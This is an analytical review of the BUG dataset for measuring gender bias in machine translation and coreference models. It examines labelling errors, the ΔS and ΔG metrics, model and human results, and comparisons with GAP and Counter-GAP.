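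The most common error arises because the search relies only on grammar. The first example begins "A physician who respects her autonomy should respect Ann's right", where "her" refers to Ann, the patient. Levy and colleagues point out that if "autonomy" were replaced with "job", "her" would refer to the physician. The grammar is identical in both versions, so no pattern based on grammar alone can tell them apart. Levy and colleagues suggest adding information about the choice of verb to the patterns.

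The sentence about the officer "who distinguished himself" does not have this problem, because English grammar requires "himself" to refer to the officer. Some patterns are therefore probably much more reliable than others. Pronouns like "himself" are uncommon, however. In Lior and Stanovsky's count of the checked sentences, "himself" makes up 11% of the masculine pronouns and "herself" 8% of the feminine ones, while "his" alone makes up 55% of the masculine ones. Levy and colleagues do not report accuracy by pattern, but the released files record which pattern found each sentence, so a user could keep only the more reliable ones.

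Gold BUG may also contain wrong labels, as "Gold" seems to mean only that a person has looked at each sentence. If Levy and colleagues had checked 1,700 sentences and discarded the 15% that failed, about 1,445 would remain, but Gold BUG has 1,720, so the failed sentences appear to still be in it. The annotators' corrections could have replaced the original labels, but according to the description of the released files, which has no mention of corrections, the pronoun determines the gender.

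### What wrong labels can do to ΔS

The effect on ΔS depends on how the errors are divided between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Levy and colleagues do not report separate error rates for the two groups, and the rates cannot be calculated from Gold BUG because the released files have no column for the annotators' verdicts.

The error rate for each label depends on how the errors are divided between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. BUG has 83,886 sentences with one of these labels, and a 15% error rate would mean about 12,600 wrong labels. If the errors are spread in proportion to group size, 15% of the labels in each group are wrong. If each group has the same number of errors, about 6,300, the rate is 11.6% in the stereotypical group and 21.1% in the smaller anti-stereotypical group.

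Suppose a translator always follows the pronoun when the label is right. When the label is wrong, as with Ann's physician, the English often does not give the person's gender, so the translator has to guess. The table treats every wrong label as such a case and ΔS as a difference in accuracy.

| Wrong labels | Translator's guess | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of each group | Random | 92.5 | 92.5 | 0 |
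| Same number in each group | Random | 94.2 | 89.5 | 4.7 |
| 15% of each group | Follows the stereotype | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Same number in each group | Follows the stereotype | 100 | 78.9 | 21.1 |

So a translator that never ignores a relevant pronoun could still have a ΔS of 15 or more. In the last two rows, it relies on stereotypes only when the sentence leaves the gender open, which ΔS is not supposed to measure. Wrong labels can also hide bias. If a translator's ΔS is 20 on correctly labelled sentences, but 15% of the sentences in each group are mislabelled and the translator guesses at random on those, the measured ΔS falls to 17.

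The error rate may be higher among anti-stereotypical sentences, because when BUG links a profession to someone else's pronoun, that pronoun has little to do with who usually holds the job. Correctly linked sentences about a physician or a captain more often have "he". In the two examples above, "her" refers to a patient and possibly to a ship, but BUG counts the physician and the captain as women in mostly male jobs. Two examples can't show how large the effect is, but a small positive ΔS on BUG is weak evidence of stereotyping unless someone checks the labels.

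The same problem affects ΔG. BUG has about a third as many feminine sentences as masculine ones, so an equal number of errors in each group would make the error rate about three times as high for the feminine sentences.

### Binary pronouns and US job figures

BUG includes only masculine and feminine pronouns, whereas WinoMT also has some sentences with "they". BUG therefore cannot show how a system treats people who use "they" or one of the newer pronouns that some non-binary people use. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that gender identity is not binary and say they are studying grammatical gender.

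The stereotype labels apply American job figures from 2015 to text about many countries and periods. The captain in the error table, for example, commanded the *Hiei*, a Japanese warship. Lior and Stanovsky note that such norms vary between cultures, and leave adapting them to future work.

*Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali* (2026) later used a translated subset of BUG to test whether its stereotypes remain meaningful in Bengali. If a stereotype disappears there, the translation may have lost it, or Bengali speakers may never have associated that job with the gender indicated by the US figures.

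## What models and people did on the BUG sentences

Levy and colleagues tested three open translation models and one coreference model on BUG. ΔG and ΔS were positive for every model and every language.

### Translation into eight languages

The translation models were Opus-MT, mBART50 and the 418-million-parameter version of M2M-100, a Facebook model that translates between 100 languages. Each translated BUG from English into eight languages, and the scoring software from the WinoMT studies identified the gender of each profession in the translations. Each cell lists the scores of Opus-MT, mBART50 and M2M-100, in that order.

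| Language | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 75.4 / 79.5 / 73.8 | 19.1 / 26.0 / 52.3 | 12.4 / 15.5 / 16.6 |
| Czech | 83.2 / 85.0 / 76.1 | 26.3 / 20.7 / 48.6 | 23.6 / 21.7 / 20.4 |
| German | 75.7 / 77.2 / 70.0 | 24.9 / 25.0 / 44.1 | 15.2 / 17.2 / 16.8 |
| Spanish | 63.4 / 62.8 / 57.1 | 20.5 / 20.1 / 43.9 | 15.5 / 15.8 / 15.5 |
| Hebrew | 75.8 / 57.7 / 73.3 | 28.4 / 14.8 / 45.9 | 24.3 / 21.2 / 20.3 |
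| Italian | 58.8 / 61.1 / 55.8 | 32.8 / 27.2 / 48.6 | 19.8 / 20.9 / 20.8 |
| Russian | 68.7 / 73.5 / 68.6 | 47.1 / 33.4 / 55.2 | 17.3 / 12.6 / 13.9 |
| Ukrainian | 67.1 / 71.5 / 67.8 | 35.4 / 26.1 / 48.4 | 17.3 / 16.2 / 15.8 |

The models differ much more in ΔG than in ΔS. M2M-100 has an average ΔG of 48.4, twice mBART50's 24.2, but all three models have an average ΔS of about 18. ΔS depends more on the language than on the model. It is close to 20 or higher for every model in Czech, Hebrew and Italian, and below 18 for every model in the other five.

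All three models were most accurate in Czech, as in the WMT 2020 study, although the Czech scoring script scores words that have only one form leniently. Levy and colleagues do not report checking the scoring software on BUG. BUG's sentences are about twice as long as WinoMT's, which probably makes it harder for the software to find the translated profession.

They suggest that mBART50 did better than M2M-100 because it is far larger, with 15 billion parameters against 418 million. The 15 billion figure is wrong. *Leveraging small language models for Text2SPARQL tasks to improve the resilience* (2024) lists mBART50 at 611 million parameters, about one and a half times the size of the M2M-100 model, so size is a weak explanation for the difference. The wrong figure probably comes from the largest version of M2M-100, which has 15 billion parameters according to Facebook AI (2020).

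ΔS also grew with the number of pronouns in the sentence. Levy and colleagues suggest that more complex syntax makes models rely more on stereotypes. The increase could also come from labeling errors, which can raise ΔS, because BUG may link the profession to the wrong pronoun more often when a sentence has several. The paper does not report label accuracy by number of pronouns, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

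When Levy and colleagues split the results by source, the only negative gap was M2M-100's ΔS on the PubMed sentences. They attributed it to noisy translations of scientific text, because the model's accuracy on those sentences was low and its ΔG was high.

### Why these scores are hard to compare with WinoMT's

Average accuracy on BUG was 69.9%, compared with 47.6% in the earlier work that Levy and colleagues cite. They attribute the difference to BUG's sentences, most of which are masculine and stereotypical, rather than to better translation. Nineteen of the 24 accuracy scores are below the 76% that a translator would get by always using the masculine, though some of the errors are cases where the software failed to detect a gender.

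Levy and colleagues add that the gaps can still be compared with those in earlier work because they are relative. This is doubtful for ΔG, which changes with the ratio of men to women if it is a difference in F1, as in WinoMT. The table shows three invented translators, whose errors all swap the gender, on a set with equal numbers of men and women and on a set with three men for every woman, roughly the ratio in BUG.

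| Translator | Accuracy, equal numbers | Accuracy, 3 to 1 | ΔG, equal numbers | ΔG, 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right for 80% of men and 80% of women | 80 | 80 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Right for 80% of men and 40% of women | 60 | 70 | 16.7 | 40.0 |
| Always writes the masculine | 50 | 75 | 66.7 | 85.7 |

The translator in the top row gets the gender right for 80% of both men and women, but it still has a ΔG of 19 on the uneven set. It translates 15 of the 75 men as women and gets 20 of the 25 women right. Only 20 of the 35 people it translates as women are women, so its feminine precision is 57%, while its masculine precision is 92%.

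At 70% accuracy for both men and women, the same calculation gives a ΔG of 23.9, almost exactly mBART50's average. The real baseline is lower, because a man isn't counted as a woman when no gender is detected. Still, mBART50's ΔG is weak evidence that it translates men more accurately. M2M-100's ΔG is about twice as high, which the ratio of men to women can't explain alone.

A masculine default may also account for some of the ΔS in the BUG results. According to Levy and colleagues, BUG has twice as many sentences with typically male jobs as with typically female ones. If that ratio is exact, and the neutral sentences have the same share of masculine pronouns as the whole set, then about 83% of the stereotypical sentences and 63% of the anti-stereotypical ones are masculine. A translator that always used the masculine would then have a ΔS of about 20. WinoMT's balanced sentences largely prevent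 this effect. Balanced BUG removes the excess of men, but Levy and colleagues report no translation scores for it.

### Language models on BUG

Sant and colleagues compared language models with dedicated translation models on Gold BUG, WinoMT and a third gender test. The language models were Llama 2, Åguila and Flor, which have six or seven billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained five example translations. All the models did better on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, and the language models showed more bias overall than the translation models.

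These models are old and small. Apart from the work on Bengali, which used a translated subset, there seem to be no results from 2025 or 2026 for language models on BUG. Recent evaluations tend to use the template sentences instead. *HALF* (2025) tests translation on 2,000 WinoMT sentences, and *The Confidence Trap* (2026) uses WinoBias and Winogender to test whether models' confidence in a pronoun matches their accuracy.

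### Coreference and retraining

For coreference, Levy and colleagues tested SpanBERT, a model from 2020 that was among the best on the standard benchmark. A sentence counts as correct if the model groups the profession with its pronoun. Grouping the pronoun with somebody else is an error, and so is leaving the profession out. They scored SpanBERT on Gold BUG, then trained it further on anti-stereotypical sentences and scored it again:

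| Model | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 65.1 | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| SpanBERT after training on anti-stereotypical BUG | 64.1 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

SpanBERT did worse the further the pronoun was from the profession. At long distances, its performance on both groups of sentences approached random choice, and ΔS, the difference in performance between the groups, shrank. A small ΔS can therefore mean that a model does poorly on both groups.

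The difference between SpanBERT's ΔS of 6.0 on BUG and the 13.5 of older coreference systems seems to come almost entirely from the test sentences. The older systems were tested on template sentences, and when Lior and Stanovsky later ran SpanBERT on template sentences, its gap was 13.1. Levy and colleagues, who compared the two figures, had suggested that SpanBERT's larger size may explain the improvement.

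A model that relies on stereotypes will keep getting anti-stereotypical sentences wrong, so retraining on them was expected to reduce that reliance. Retraining halved ΔS, which Levy and colleagues describe as an error reduction of more than 50%, but the share of sentences the model got wrong rose slightly, from 34.9% to 35.9%.

ΔS can shrink because a model improves on anti-stereotypical sentences or because it gets worse on stereotypical ones. Levy and colleagues do not give the separate scores, but the overall figures allow an estimate. If accuracy on neutral sentences fell by the same one point as overall accuracy, then the model got about 17 more of the 865 stereotypical sentences wrong and about 5 more of the 420 anti-stereotypical ones right. Most of the narrowing would then come from lower accuracy on stereotypical sentences. The estimate would change if most of the overall drop came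 from the neutral sentences.

The sample is also small enough for chance to matter. With 420 anti-stereotypical sentences, the 95% margin of error on ΔS is about ±5.6 points, so 2.9 is not clearly different from zero and 6.0 only just is. The margin on the change in ΔS could be narrower because both versions of the model answered the same questions, but calculating it would require their individual answers.

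It is unclear whether the test sentences were new to the retrained model. Levy and colleagues call Gold BUG a held-out set, but they give the size of the training set as 29,900, and BUG has 29,877 anti-stereotypical sentences. Without the 420 in Gold BUG, there would be about 29,500. Levy's description of the released files lists no training split or training script to settle this. If the 420 sentences were in the training data, the model would have been trained on their answers, and ΔS would look better than it should.

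The paper also lacks a comparison with SpanBERT trained on the same number of ordinary BUG sentences. The improvement could therefore come from training on this kind of text rather than from the choice of anti-stereotypical examples.

This approach may have limits. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing individual words leaves misleading correlations between combinations of words, while balancing every combination would leave a model nothing to learn. They accept that balancing is worthwhile for reducing social bias, but expect it to be only a partial solution.

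### People under time pressure

A coreference model that relies on stereotypes may make the same mistakes as a hurried reader. To test this, Lior and Stanovsky recruited 33 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing service and gave them too little time to read the sentences.

They first measured each person's normal reading speed. In the main experiment, each sentence stayed on screen for 75%, 50% or 25% of the time that person would normally need to read it. Participants then answered a question such as "What is the gender of the cashier?", choosing from male, female, neutral and unknown. Half the questions were not about gender, so that participants would not just look for pronouns.

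Lior and Stanovsky tested SpanBERT and a second coreference model, s2e, on the same sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and the gap between them.

| | BUG sentences | Gap | Template sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 75% of normal time | 87.8 / 82.8 | 5.0 | 89.8 / 89.7 | 0.1 |
| People, 50% | 85.7 / 79.1 | 6.5 | 88.8 / 87.6 | 1.2 |
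| People, 25% | 82.6 / 75.7 | 6.9 | 78.7 / 78.5 | 0.2 |
| SpanBERT | 62.2 / 60.0 | 2.2 | 86.5 / 73.4 | 13.1 |
| s2e | 61.7 / 59.3 | 2.4 | 91.3 / 77.7 | 13.6 |

Models had a large gap on the template sentences and people had almost none, but on BUG people had the larger gap. Lior and Stanovsky suggest that people quickly learn the templates and then no longer need stereotypes to answer. Models did so badly on the real sentences that relying on stereotypes helped them little.

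The second explanation weakens the case that the models are fairer than people. The models got about 60% of the BUG sentences right, while people got at least 75% right even with a quarter of their normal time. The sample also had only 431 stereotypical and 271 anti-stereotypical BUG sentences, so the models' gaps have a margin of error of about 7 points. The difference between people and models on BUG could therefore be due to chance, although the models' 13-point gap on the templates is much too large to be explained that way.

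Lior and Stanovsky's scoring may have hidden some human bias. They ignored answers that gave the opposite gender to the pronoun, because they did not consider these coreference errors. But a reader who misses "her" and assumes that a surgeon is a man would give that kind of answer.

In a second experiment, participants built each sentence word by word, choosing the right next word from two options. Lior and Stanovsky recorded how long participants took to choose the pronoun. People took longer when the pronoun went against the stereotype, but only in about the slowest half of responses on BUG and the slowest 20% on the templates.

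Lior and Stanovsky conclude that the models' bias resembles that of people with limited attention and is likely to appear in any real-world dataset. But the models tended to fail on jobs with a very uneven gender split, while people also made mistakes on less stereotypical jobs. Lior and Stanovsky caution that crowdsourcing is less reliable than a laboratory experiment and that they collected no demographic information about participants. Their results cover only English and American stereotypes.

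### Different sentences in each group

The main objection to BUG is that its stereotypical and anti-stereotypical groups contain different sentences. If one group is harder, a model will score differently on the two even if stereotypes don't affect its predictions. WinoBias avoids this by using the same sentence with "he" and with "she".

*The Gap on GAP* (Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz, 2020) studied this problem in GAP, the earlier collection of Wikipedia sentences. GAP's feminine examples contain 6.30 personal names on average, compared with 5.55 in the masculine ones, and their correct names are further from the pronoun. A program that picks a name at random has no gender bias, but its accuracy on the feminine examples was 85% of its accuracy on the masculine ones.

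Kocijan and colleagues corrected for this by giving some examples more weight than others, so that the two groups matched on both properties. The random program then scored equally on men and women. The scores of most of the 16 real models they retested changed only a little, so the problem in GAP was usually small. Weighting corrects only for differences that researchers have measured.

In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) instead changed the sentences. They took passages from fiction that mention two men and two women, and made three more versions of each. One version swaps the names within each gender. The other two turn the men into women and the women into men, and change pronouns and words such as "lady" to match. Annotators checked that the pronoun still referred to the person in the same role, which left 1,002 sets of four.

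A large version of SpanBERT was 5.3 points more accurate on men than on women in GAP. On Counter-GAP's original passages, it was 3.2 points more accurate on women, but on the full matched set it was 1.9 points more accurate on men. GAP's Wikipedia text and Counter-GAP's fiction differ in many ways, but both Counter-GAP results come from the same passages, so matching them was enough to reverse the gap.

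Averaging over a matched set can still hide bias, because the errors cancel out if a model fails on the woman in one passage and on the man in another. Xie and colleagues therefore count how often a model's result changes when the gender changes, and subtract how often it changes when only the names do. BERT-large, another language model, had an accuracy gap of 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. But its results changed in 12.6% of the comparisons across genders and 10.3% of those within a gender, a significant difference.

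The same remedy would be hard to apply to BUG because most of its sentences come from Wikipedia. Kocijan and colleagues warn that swapping genders in Wikipedia text can produce false or absurd statements about historical figures, or about men giving birth. Xie and colleagues chose fiction partly for this reason, and removed passages about real people.

Levy and colleagues report that the average distance between the profession and the pronoun is 6.4 words in BUG's stereotypical sentences and 6.3 in its anti-stereotypical ones, so distance is unlikely to explain ΔS. They do not give the same comparison for masculine and feminine sentences, the two groups that differed in GAP. They also do not compare the number of other people mentioned or the mix of professions.

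The mix of professions may affect the gap. SpanBERT's gap was 2.2 points on Lior and Stanovsky's BUG sample, which they balanced across professions, and 6.0 points on the whole of Gold BUG. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference too could be due to chance.
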